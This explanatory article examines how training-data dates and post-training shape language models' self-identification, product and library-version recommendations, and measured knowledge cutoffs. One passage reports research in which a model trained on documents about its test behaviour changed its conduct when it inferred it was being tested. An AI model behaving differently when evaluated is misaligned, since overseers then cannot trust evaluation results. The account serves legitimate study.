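# How the Dates of Pretraining Data Shape What Language Models Know About Products and About Themselves

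## Why would training dates affect what a model says about products and about itself?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that a developer gathers up to some date. The developer usually announces a new model's name well after that date, so the text rarely mentions the model that learns from it. It does mention older models and rival ones, often at length. Partly for this reason, some assistants give the wrong name when a user asks who they are. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a 2026 survey of 102 models, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 has answered a bare "hi" by introducing itself as Claude, which is made by Anthropic.

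Other models identify themselves as an older version. *Azure Open AI GPT-4 model* (Lapitski, 2023) describes a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud service that gave its model name as GPT-3. Microsoft calls such answers "expected behavior" and attributes them to the dates involved. GPT-4's training data ran to September 2021 and OpenAI released the model in March 2023, so the data contained no information about GPT-4. Later models still make this mistake. *Why are LLMs misidentifying themselves?*, a user's post, shows Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 introducing itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

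Dates explain GPT-4's error better than they explain Kimi's. An old corpus explains why Kimi's own name would be missing, and may explain why the name Claude was available instead, but it doesn't explain why Kimi uses that name rather than the name of any other assistant on the web. Some observers suspect distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. To tell these explanations apart, one has to know at what stage of its development a model can pick up a name.

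### From predicting text to answering as an assistant

Developers build an assistant in two phases. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a pretraining corpus, a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) points out that a base model may follow a question with another question instead of an answer, because questions often follow questions in the corpus.

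Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues where an assistant answers a user well. In later stages, the developer adjusts the model toward answers that people prefer, or that a second model trained on people's choices scores highly. Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining. Šekrst gives the example of about 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion, or roughly one for every 6,700. The fine-tuning text still has a large effect on how the model talks about itself, because it consists almost entirely of an assistant speaking.

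Two other pieces of text shape each conversation, and users rarely see either. The model's developer, or a company running its own product on the model, places a system prompt before the conversation, which may state the model's name and today's date. The chat template uses special tokens to mark which turns belong to the user and which to the assistant. OpenAI warns that its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, will not work correctly without the format they were trained on.

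The template is the cue under which post-training taught the model to speak as an assistant. When Šekrst gave fine-tuned models their tasks without it, most of what they had learned to say about themselves did not appear, and they fell back toward base-model behaviour. No rewording of the questions had as large an effect. The models in that study were small (410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the size of the effect in a commercial assistant is unknown. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from larger models. In 13 of the 25 it examined, the assistant's marker alone set a message apart in the model's internal representations.

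### An invented timeline

Suppose a company called Northmoor released an assistant named Tansy 2 last March and is now building its successor. A competitor sells Osprey 4 and will release Osprey 5 in April. These names and dates are invented.

| Date | Event | What the new model could have learned about its own name, Tansy 3 | About its predecessor, Tansy 2 | About its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
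| January | The pretraining corpus ends | Nothing, since nobody has chosen the name | Ten months of reviews, manuals and posted conversations | Plenty about Osprey 4, nothing about Osprey 5 |
| June | Northmoor chooses the name | Still nothing: a decision in a meeting changes no weights | No change | No change, although Osprey 5 has now been on sale for two months |
| July | Staff write the fine-tuning examples | The name, if they put it in the examples | That Tansy 2 is now the older version, if someone writes this down | Osprey 5, if an example happens to mention it |
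| September | Release | Nothing new in the weights; a system prompt can state the name in each conversation | The same | The same |

Pretraining might well continue into the spring, but the documents would still stop in January. The articles about Tansy 3 that fill the web in September will come too late for Tansy 3. They will go into the corpus of Tansy 4, which will then have far more information about Tansy 3 than about itself.

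July matters most for the model's own name, and the outcome depends on what Northmoor's staff do then. If they write a few hundred dialogues in which the assistant says it is Tansy 3, the model can learn to say so. If they write none, the training data will contain a great deal of text about Tansy 2 and Osprey 4 but none about Tansy 3. The model might still produce "Tansy 3" by extending the series, but the corpus gives much more support to the names people were using. If the staff save effort by collecting example answers from Osprey 4, some of those answers may contain the words "I am Osprey".

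Some real models have had gaps longer than eight months between the end of the corpus and release; the gap for GPT-4 was eighteen months. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation gives the models' knowledge cutoff as June 2024, and *The Identity Crisis* (Liang, 2025) still described gpt-oss-120b as new in August 2025, about fourteen months later.

"January" in the table is also a simplification, because a model's cutoff can mean three different dates. The declared cutoff is the date to which a developer says the training data or reliable knowledge extends. The effective cutoff is the date to which tests show that a model's knowledge of some source or subject extends, and it can differ from the declared one. The self-reported cutoff is the date a model gives when asked where its knowledge ends, and Microsoft tells its customers not to rely on it.

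### Knowing a name and answering to it

Answers about identity draw on three things that can each be wrong independently. Product knowledge covers the facts a model can state about named products, such as who makes Claude or which version of a programming library is the latest. Default identity is the name and maker the model gives for itself when no system prompt supplies them. Self-description is what the model says it is and can do, including whether it is a person or a program, whether it can open a web page, and where its knowledge stops.

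When Kimi called itself Claude, its product knowledge was fine and only its default identity was wrong. Anthropic does make Claude, and both Claude and Kimi are AI assistants. GPT-4's answer had the right maker but an outdated version, which is what stale product knowledge would produce. A model can also describe itself wrongly when its product knowledge and default identity are correct. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A model could give that answer without being confused about which company's assistant it was.

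An identity mismatch is an answer in which a model gives a name or maker other than its official one. Some published counts use a narrower definition. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a 2026 survey of 190 models, counts a mismatch only when the name falls outside the model's official family, so Claude Haiku 4.5 calling itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet would count as correct. The mismatch rate in such a survey can therefore be low even if models often get their version wrong.

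The least obvious distinction is between knowing facts about a name and applying that name to oneself. Šekrst cites work from 1979 by John Perry and David Lewis on a similar distinction in people, between referring to oneself and referring to the person one happens to be. A woman who has lost her memory could read every newspaper report about a missing person and learn that person's age, job and street without realising that the reports are about her. More reports like these would not help, because she lacks a different kind of information, which is that she is the missing person.

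Marks and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment that shows the same two ingredients in a language model. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of one statement, that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but included no examples of an assistant responding in German. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The documents supplied the fact about Pangolin, and the instruction linked Pangolin to the model.

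For Northmoor, this means that documents alone might not be enough. Suppose the company noticed the problem in August and ran continued pretraining on its own draft announcements for Tansy 3. Continued pretraining is further next-token training of an existing model on newer or selected documents. The model could then describe Tansy 3 accurately when asked about it. Whether it would give that name when asked "Who are you?" would depend on whether anything had connected the name with the assistant's turn in a dialogue. Where that connection already exists, documents seem to have more effect on how the model behaves. Marks and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents about how Llama Nemotron behaves during tests. The model began to behave that way when it was told, or could infer, that it was being tested.

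Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer an account of how training dates could affect what a model says about itself without anyone intending it. On their view, a base model can continue text in the voice of many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Early in post-training, the model learns that the Assistant is an AI, and it then fills in the rest of the character from the AIs in its corpus. If the fine-tuning examples do not specify a name, the name would presumably come from the corpus too, from whichever assistants people had written about by its end date. *Who do LLMs self identify as* explains that early models mostly identified as ChatGPT because it set the pattern for AI assistants after its release, so virtually any model trained as an assistant said that OpenAI had made it. For DeepSeek V3, which has called itself ChatGPT,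 the survey instead mentions distillation as a common explanation. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey does not test either directly. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers.

### Four sources of an answer about identity

A model's answer to "Who are you?" can draw on pretraining text, post-training examples, the system prompt, and inference from the conversation. A single answer is seldom enough to determine how much each source contributed.

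Pretraining text supplies the names a model can draw on, and its end date limits which names those are. Post-training examples can then teach the model to call itself by one of those names or by a new one. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, 64 of the 102 models consistently gave their official names without a system prompt. That is too many to explain by luck, so their weights must carry the names, and in most cases post-training is the likeliest source. Some explanations written for users omit the role of post-training. Microsoft says that a model asked for its version might be right "purely by chance", and Liang argues that a model can only guess, since the company assigns the final name after training. That may be a fair description of exact version numbers, but as a general claim it doesn't fit the later surveys.

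The system prompt is the easiest of the four to observe, because an experimenter can remove it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o questions that presupposed the wrong identity, such as which version of Claude it was. The model corrected them on the public website, but a supposedly identical version gave confused answers through the programming interface, which leaves out the website's instructions. The two versions may also have differed in other ways. Anthropic publishes a sample prompt for developers who want Claude to identify itself correctly. It names the assistant, its maker and the current model.

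Companies that host models sometimes add system prompts without saying so, which makes the other sources harder to measure. According to Liang, the hosting service OpenRouter began adding a default prompt with the model's name after users complained of confused answers. The 190-model survey screened for hidden prompts by sending a one-token message such as "hi" and checking the service's token count. A count above about ten suggested that someone had inserted extra text.

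The remaining possibility is that a model with no name in its prompt infers one from the conversation, including the language the user writes in. Claude Opus 4.8, which was released in May 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8*, 2026), gave wrong names in the survey only when the questions were in Chinese. The Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave no wrong names in Chinese but gave them at high rates in Korean, Russian and Spanish. The survey's explanation is that Chinese text from an AI assistant is more likely to come from a Chinese assistant such as DeepSeek. If so, the language of the question changes which name in the corpus is the best guess.

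A leading question can get a model to identify itself as another company's assistant. The same survey included the question "Are you X?" for ten real assistants outside each model's own family and for three invented names, to measure how readily the model says yes to any name. More models said yes to "Are you Qwen?" than to any other suggestion, and almost none said yes to Mistral or Llama.

A single reply sometimes appears to combine information from several sources. Radchenko, in *Strange name of the model Claude Sonnet 4*, posted an answer from Claude Sonnet 4 inside Cursor, a program for writing code. The answer identified the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, and then as the "Claude Sonnet 4" version built into Cursor. A forum member's explanation was that the model had learned only the name "Claude" for itself and that the version came from older text in its training data.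 The mention of Cursor presumably came from Cursor's system prompt, and perhaps "Claude Sonnet 4" did too. This is a guess, since nobody in the thread had access to the training data or the full prompt, but it would explain the two incompatible version names.

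## How does the end date of a corpus decide which products a model knows and suggests?

A product that launches after the corpus ends, like Osprey 5 in the invented timeline, does not appear in it. The corpus has little text about a product that goes on sale three months before the end, because people have had little time to write about it, whereas they may have been writing about its older competitors for years.

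Some arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. Suppose people publish 1,000 documents a month about each of two products. If the older product launched 36 months before the corpus ends, the corpus contains 36,000 documents about it. If the newer one launched 3 months before the end, the corpus contains 3,000, so the older product has 12 times as many. The ratio falls if the corpus ends later:

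| Time from the newer product's launch to the end of the corpus | Documents about the older product | Documents about the newer product | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 36,000 | 3,000 | 12 to 1 |
| 12 months | 45,000 | 12,000 | 3.75 to 1 |
| 24 months | 57,000 | 24,000 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 36 months | 69,000 | 36,000 | 1.9 to 1 |

After three years on sale, the newer product has about half as many documents as its competitor, although people write about both equally often.

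The example assumes that documents about both products appear at the same constant monthly rate, and that the corpus includes every document exactly once. These assumptions don't hold for real products. If people wrote 4,000 documents a month about the newer product, the ratio in the first row would fall to 3 to 1, and a burst of reviews at launch would lower it too. A loss of interest in the older product would barely change the ratio. Even if everyone had stopped writing about it on the day the newer one launched, the ratio would still be 11 to 1, because the earlier documents would remain online.

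People keep using old versions of software long after newer ones come out. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) examined about 70,000 files in which Python projects list the libraries, or packages of ready-made functions, that they depend on. Developers often name an exact version in these files. For the three libraries the paper studied most closely, the versions in use spanned nearly the whole release history, and many projects relied on versions several years old. These projects keep adding to the stock of code written for old versions.

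Repeated copies of the same page can widen the gap further. Much of the text in pretraining corpora comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a new snapshot of the web every month or two, and the same page can appear in many snapshots. If a monthly crawl collected every page in the example each time, the corpus would hold 666,000 copies of pages about the older product and 6,000 about the newer one, a ratio of 111 to 1. This is an extreme case, because real crawls miss pages and developers remove duplicates, but the ratio also depends on how they remove them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a public corpus built from 96 snapshots. The team first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest, which discarded as much as 90% of the text in the oldest ones. Models trained on the result performed poorly, so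 the team switched to removing duplicates only within each snapshot. This means a page that stays online for years can enter the corpus many times.

### How the number of documents affects recall

The best-known evidence that these counts matter dates from 2022. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions in the corpora used to train several open models. They treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. The largest model they tested, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

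Questions with few relevant documents don't seem to be harder in themselves. People who could read the background text did best on them, the opposite of the models. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained the model again. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, which the first model already answered badly. This is good evidence that the documents themselves cause the difference in accuracy, although the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model was also slightly worse overall.

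The counts are approximate. Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of 300 documents by hand and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points as the number of documents grew a thousandfold. If that gain were spread evenly, each tenfold increase would add about 10 points, and the 12-to-1 gap in the example would correspond to about 11. This rough conversion comes from one old model and isn't a forecast for current ones. But it does show that recall depends on the ratio between document counts, so going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

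Which documents are relevant also depends on the question asked about a product. If a new phone appears in 3,000 documents but only 40 give its battery capacity, the relevant count for a question about the battery is closer to 40. Kandpal and colleagues found that when few documents contained both the subject and the answer, counts of documents with only the subject, or only the answer, no longer predicted accuracy. A model could therefore know that a recent product exists, and who makes it, while getting most of its specifications wrong.

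Larger models recalled more. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model. But the researchers estimated that a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions with few relevant documents. That estimate assumes that only size changes, but later models have also improved in other ways. Accuracy still depended on popularity a year later. *Head-to-Tail* (2023), a test of factual knowledge, reports that GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2-70B were less accurate on less popular subjects than on popular ones, and least accurate on rare ones.

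Neither study looked at when the documents were written. Both show that recall depends on how much relevant text there is, and applying that result to launch dates relies on the accumulation argument above. Recommending a product also differs from answering a trivia question such as where Dante was born, which has one correct answer. A user who asks which library to install has several reasonable options, so the model has to favour one name over others it can also recall. The 3,000 documents about the newer product may be enough for the model to recall it, but the 36,000 documents about its competitor also affect which of the two it recommends.

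### Chatbot text in recent snapshots

The date of a corpus affects the kind of text it contains as well as the products it covers. The FineWeb team trained two small models on each of the 96 snapshots, and some snapshots produced much better models than others. In Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the team's longer account of the project, they wondered whether the last few snapshots did well partly because they contained more text written by chatbots.

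Because no method reliably detects such text, they used as a proxy the frequency in each snapshot of seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant up to the snapshot labelled 2023-14, from spring 2023, and then rose steeply. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

The timing fits the explanation that chatbots wrote a growing share of the web. The team cautioned that people also use these phrases and that much of ChatGPT's output contains none of them. They concluded that chatbot text did not seem to do drastic harm, at least in small training runs, and that larger runs might turn out differently. They did not claim that it had made the recent snapshots better for training.

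The rise in the seven phrases doesn't measure how often recent web pages mention ChatGPT or Claude, because six of the phrases have nothing to do with AI and none contains the name of an assistant. It does suggest that the date on a page has become a weaker guide to the age of its contents. A tutorial that a chatbot wrote in 2025 may recommend whatever was popular in the chatbot's own corpus, which could have ended a year or two earlier. If this is common, newer corpora would contain new pages that recommend old products. The FineWeb team did not test for this.

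### Old functions and old versions in generated code

The effect is easiest to look for in the code a model writes, because libraries have dated releases and their makers record what changed. When developers replace a function in a library, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, which means it still works but programmers should stop using it. PyTorch, a machine learning library, deprecated `torch.gels` in 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, which it then deprecated in 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A corpus that ends in 2023 can contain all three functions.

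Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 such replacements from eight Python libraries. They then found 28,125 real functions that used either the old or the new version, cut each one off just before the relevant line, and asked seven models to write the next line. Six of the models were small ones built for code and the seventh was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When a model wrote either the old function or its replacement, it wrote the old one 25% to 38% of the time. (Most completions used some other function altogether, and these percentages leave them out.)

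The models used the deprecated function 70% to 90% of the time in code that had originally used it, but only 9% to 18% of the time in code that had used the replacement. The probabilities that the six open models gave to the two functions shifted with the surrounding code in the same way. This complicates the accumulation argument, because the search had found about twice as many functions with the replacements as with the deprecated versions. If training data had a similar balance, a simple count would favour the replacements. A model seems to choose the function that is common in code similar to what it is given, so someone maintaining an old project would get more deprecated functions.

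The models used deprecated functions most often when the old and new versions were hardest to tell apart. PyTorch moved many of its functions to a new location without changing how they worked, so the surrounding code looked the same before and after. The models used the deprecated version roughly 50% to 70% of the time for PyTorch, compared with less than 20% for NumPy, a library for numerical work.

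The models that replaced these also have trouble with versions. The benchmark *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether a model can write Python code for a stated version of a library, and checks the code by running it. Leading models of the time solved 48% to 51% of the problems, according to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026). The failures include errors of every kind, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often the models gave outdated answers.

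In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the age of the library versions that models suggest. They gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and asked them to note a version number beside each library they used. Every model's median version was released before its cutoff, with gaps ranging from 9 to 31 months across models. Both ends of that range are uncertain because they belong to Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, whose developers publish no cutoff, so the researchers relied on the dates those models gave when asked. For GPT-5.4, whose cutoff OpenAI does publish, the gap was about 16 months.

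Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 both came out in early 2026, but the median software version they suggested dated from the summer of 2023. A user who followed their advice on the day of release would typically have installed software about two and a half years old.

The models also tended to suggest the same old version of a library. Requests, a popular library for fetching web pages, has more than 50 published versions, but 75% of the suggestions for it were version 2.31.0. For NumPy, 43% were version 1.24.3. According to the paper, a version that came out years before the cutoff appears in far more documentation and project files than a recent one, as in the accumulation example. The questions may also have contributed. About three-quarters of them date from 2020 to 2022, and if old code leads models to old functions, old questions might lead them to old versions.

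Models sometimes erred in the other direction. Six of them suggested NumPy 2.2.5, which came out in April 2025, after their listed cutoffs. The researchers concluded that the models had extended the series of version numbers, much as Northmoor's invented model might produce "Tansy 3" from Tansy 2. That may be right, but four of the six cutoffs are self-reported, so some of these models may have seen the version in training.

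*LibEvoBench* comes closer to separating the effect of accumulation from that of the cutoff. Cipollone and colleagues built roughly 125,000 test items from 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Each item required a model to fill in a missing function call, name a function from its description, or list the inputs a function accepts in a given version. The researchers divided the functions into stable ones, which were the same in every version, and evolving ones, which developers had added, removed or changed. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

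Accuracy on stable functions was about the same for old and new versions of a library, but accuracy on evolving functions fell as the versions became more recent. For PyTorch, the gap between stable and evolving functions grew from 7.5 points in the oldest version to 24.8 in the newest for GPT-5.1, and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Sonnet 4.6. Letting the models reason before answering raised their scores, but the trend persisted. Among three sizes of Qwen3.5 trained on the same corpus, larger models scored higher overall, as with BLOOM, but all three declined almost in parallel as the versions became newer.

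Models were less accurate on newer versions even when those versions came out before their cutoffs. The researchers compared each version's release date with each model's declared cutoff. For models whose cutoffs fell within the period covered, accuracy on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points across versions released before the cutoff, and by a further 8.3 points after it. The most recent models had cutoffs later than every version in the benchmark, and their accuracy still declined toward the newest versions. The researchers therefore attribute the decline to how much code using each version had accumulated by the time of training.

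This is the most direct evidence that being in the corpus isn't enough, but it doesn't quite prove that accumulation is the reason. Nobody outside the companies can count the code in GPT-5.5's training data, and the researchers did not have counts for the other models either. Recently added functions might also be more specialised, and so harder to recall regardless of their age. The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues makes accumulation the more likely explanation, but repeating that experiment with dated versions of a library would be a much better test.

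Cipollone and colleagues found that adding the version number to prompts that already described the function barely changed accuracy. Many of the errors were hard to notice because models that didn't know a recent function usually wrote a more common one that existed in the requested version, so the code might run without any warning. Sonnet 4.6 also showed no sign of recognising the gap in its knowledge. It had a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks, each of which stated the version, and never used it.

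### Two versions of one guideline

The Infectious Diseases Society of America repeatedly revised its guidelines on treating COVID-19 as evidence came in. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* compared the August 2021 version with the June 2023 version and generated 363 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. It then tested several generations of OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models on the same questions.

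GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, whose cutoffs came before June 2023, did significantly worse than the newer models. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, whose cutoffs came later, all scored above 90%. The researchers attribute the improvement to the dates of the training data rather than to model size alone.

The result is consistent with an effect of the dates, but the comparison can't isolate that effect because the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways. For example, Llama-3.3-70B has more than five times as many parameters as Llama-2-13B. Questions about recommendations that had not changed would have helped, as stable functions did in *LibEvoBench*. If the older models had answered those questions well and the questions about changed recommendations badly, the dates would be a much stronger explanation.

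Differences between the two tests could explain why the scores were high here, while on code a cutoff later than the release did not remove the problem. On a multiple-choice question, a model only has to recognise the right answer, which is easier than producing it. There were also intermediate versions between the two guidelines, so some of the changed recommendations had probably been public for a year or more by June 2023. Finally, a major change in COVID-19 treatment attracts news coverage and medical commentary, so enough documents about it can accumulate in a few months, whereas a new input to a PyTorch function may appear in little more than the manual.

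### AI model names and product recommendations

The names of AI models in code seem to have the same problem. A program that sends questions to an assistant over the internet has to include the name of the model that should answer. Suppose a developer asks Northmoor's Tansy 3 to write a program that uses the rival assistant Osprey. Osprey 5 came out in April, too late for Tansy 3's corpus, so Tansy 3 will probably write a program that uses Osprey 4. Tansy 4 might have nine months of text about Osprey 5 in its corpus, but it would have more about Osprey 4, including many working programs that contain the older name. If the pattern for library versions also holds for model names, Tansy 4 would still write the older name some of the time.

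The code studies above counted functions and library versions, not model names. Cases like Claude Haiku 4.5 introducing itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet are anecdotes about what a model calls itself rather than what it writes in a program. It is therefore uncertain how often assistants put outdated model names into code. The mistake may go unnoticed for a while, because the program works until the provider withdraws the old model. Until then, the user gets answers from an older and possibly worse model.

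Language models clearly tend to choose older releases when they recommend a version of a software library, but this is weaker evidence about how they recommend other products, such as phones or running shoes. Much of the text about a consumer product appears around its launch, which reduces the advantage of older products, and reviewers often compare a new product with the one it replaces and tell readers to buy the new one. An assistant may also have a search tool, or post-training that discourages it from naming specific brands. The effect of age is easy to confuse with that of popularity, since a brand that has sold well for twenty years would appear in more documents than a newcomer even if both had launched products on the same day.

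To find out, researchers could adapt the method that Wang, Wu and colleagues used for libraries. They could ask several generations of one model family, with search turned off, to recommend products in categories with frequent releases, and record the launch date of every product suggested. If the median launch date trailed each model's cutoff by a year or more, but newer products with equally heavy coverage were not at the same disadvantage, the accumulation of text would be a good explanation. If the models left out those products too, the cause would have to be something other than the amount of text.

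## How is the real end of a model's knowledge measured, and why does the model misstate it?

Measuring how far a model's recommendations trail its cutoff requires a cutoff date. In their library study, Wang, Wu and colleagues used the developers' dates for some models and asked the other models for theirs. These two kinds of date can be years apart, and tests of what a model knows often give a third. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) recorded in *LLMLagBench* a declared cutoff of July 2024 (OpenAI's documentation gives June), an effective cutoff of September 2023 and a self-reported cutoff of September 2021.

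### What developers declare

Anthropic has published two dates for many of its models. In May 2026, its *Models overview* defined the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and the training data cutoff as the end of the broader range of data used. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said the training data ran through July 2025 but the model's knowledge was most reliable only through January. When the training data ended, people had presumably not yet written much about the preceding six months.

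Anthropic still distinguishes the reliable knowledge cutoff from the training data cutoff, but the dates are now harder to find. In October 2026 the overview page gave only June 2026 for all four current models and referred readers to Anthropic's Transparency Hub for each model's two cutoffs. Anthropic (2026) gives neither date in the hub's summary tables for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. In September the page for the older Haiku 4.5 still listed both, with reliable knowledge to February 2025 and training data to July 2025. A help page for ordinary users gave only the July date, so its readers would have expected reliable knowledge to extend five months later than the developer documentation stated.

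A declared date can also change after release. In July 2025, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge as most extensive and reliable up to March 2025. Later that year, Pęzik and colleagues listed January 2025 as the date Anthropic declared for the same model.

Other companies define their dates differently or publish none. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists exact dates for two OpenAI models, 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. Google declares March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but reports a limit of January 2025 for some subjects. The list has no official date for the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

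### Finding the version of a page that fits best

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that compares how well a model predicts different versions of the same Wikipedia article. People keep editing Wikipedia, so if a model predicts the March 2020 version of an article better than any earlier or later version, it probably learned from text close to that version. The test doesn't use the developer's date or the model's own answer.

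The team took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then ran the first 512 tokens of every version through a model and computed its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, the formula is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

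where p is the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. If a model gave every token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. Lower values mean better predictions.

The differences in perplexity between versions of an article are small. Suppose two versions of a 100-token article about a company differ only in the five tokens that name the chief executive. The model gives each of the other 95 tokens a probability of 0.5. It learned the old name, so it gives those five tokens a probability of 0.4 each in the old version but only 0.01 each in the new one. The perplexity is then 2.02 for the old version and 2.43 for the new one. An unrelated edit to the same article could easily hide a difference of that size, so the test needs many articles.

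For each month, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest. Raw perplexities aren't comparable between unrelated models, so they rescaled each model's averages to run from 0 in its best month to 1 in its worst. The best month is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The curve often has a broad low stretch instead of a sharp dip, and the researchers recommend reading the result as a spread of dates.

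Three families of older open models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, had a sharp minimum in March 2020, which was correct because their corpus contained a copy of Wikipedia from that month. Newer models best fitted text much older than their corpora would suggest. RedPajama's corpus included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best fitted versions from mid-2019. Falcon-RW learned from web pages collected up to February 2023, but its best fit was around January 2020.

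Model size made little difference to the measured date. Smaller versions of Pythia and of Meta's LLaMA had noisier curves, but the minimum fell at the same date as for the larger versions. The method also gave consistent dates with as few as 100 articles.

Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data for passages resembling the Wikipedia articles and matched each passage to the closest monthly version. They found two reasons why the newer models fitted old text.

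One reason is that new web crawls contain a lot of old text. A 2023 Common Crawl snapshot includes versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016. In RedPajama's training data, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, even though the developers had added the complete 2023 copy. Documents about a product accumulate in a similar way after its launch, but many of the old documents in these crawls are outdated versions of pages that somebody has since corrected.

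The other cause is incomplete removal of duplicates. Falcon-RW's developers excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its articles on other sites remained. In C4, a public corpus cleaned to remove repeated passages, the team found two documents that differed only in their spacing. Some of the duplicates in RedPajama were exact copies.

A comparison of two Pythia models supports this explanation. The first was trained on a corpus that included three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia to give it more weight. The second was trained on a version of the corpus without those duplicates. Its results no longer showed the sharp minimum, and it fitted older text. Deduplication had removed the extra copies of the recent version but kept older versions because they weren't exact matches.

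The method requires the probability of every token, which most companies don't provide for their commercial models. It also finds the date of the Wikipedia version that a model fits best, not the date of the latest fact the model can recall. RedPajama, for example, may well have learned about some events of 2022 from news articles.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared the Wikipedia dates with the known ends of the pretraining data for 13 base models and found an average difference of 2.71 years. They treat this as an error in estimating when the corpus ended. Cheng and colleagues had set out to measure something else, so the figure shows how far the two dates can diverge more than it shows that the method fails.

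Van Adrichem and colleagues propose a simpler test for the end of the corpus itself. They give a base model the words "In 1960 there" and look at the next word, which should be "was" or "were". They repeat this for later years until "is", "are" and "will" together become more likely than the past tense. That year differed from the end of the corpus by an average of 0.85 years. Old pages may affect this test less because people write more about the past than the future. A page from 2019 seldom contains "In 2022 there", so most text with those words would come from 2022 or later. Adding the month made the test slightly more accurate on average, but it put one model's date at January 2029, five years too late.

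### Testing models on the news

Pęzik and colleagues tested models more directly by asking them about events. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a DeepSeek model to turn them into about 8,400 candidate questions, and checked these by hand. They kept 1,713 questions whose answers nobody could have reliably predicted, about seven per week. One question was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because the holiday always falls on 5 May.

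The prompt tells a model to answer briefly, without speculating, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't. The DeepSeek model then compares each answer with the correct one and scores it 0, 1 or 2. Its scores agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions. A model could still guess the right answer to some questions, such as which of two named players won a tennis match.

To find the date at which the scores fall, the researchers used an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). It divides the scores, in order of the events' dates, into segments with different averages. The boundaries between segments are called changepoints. If a division has m changepoints, its cost is

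$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment } j)+\beta m$$

PELT finds the division of the scores that minimizes the sum of C over all segments plus a fixed penalty β for each changepoint. When looking for shifts in an average, a common choice for C is the sum of the squared distances between the scores in a segment and their mean. Without the penalty, the algorithm could divide the scores into tiny segments that fit almost perfectly.

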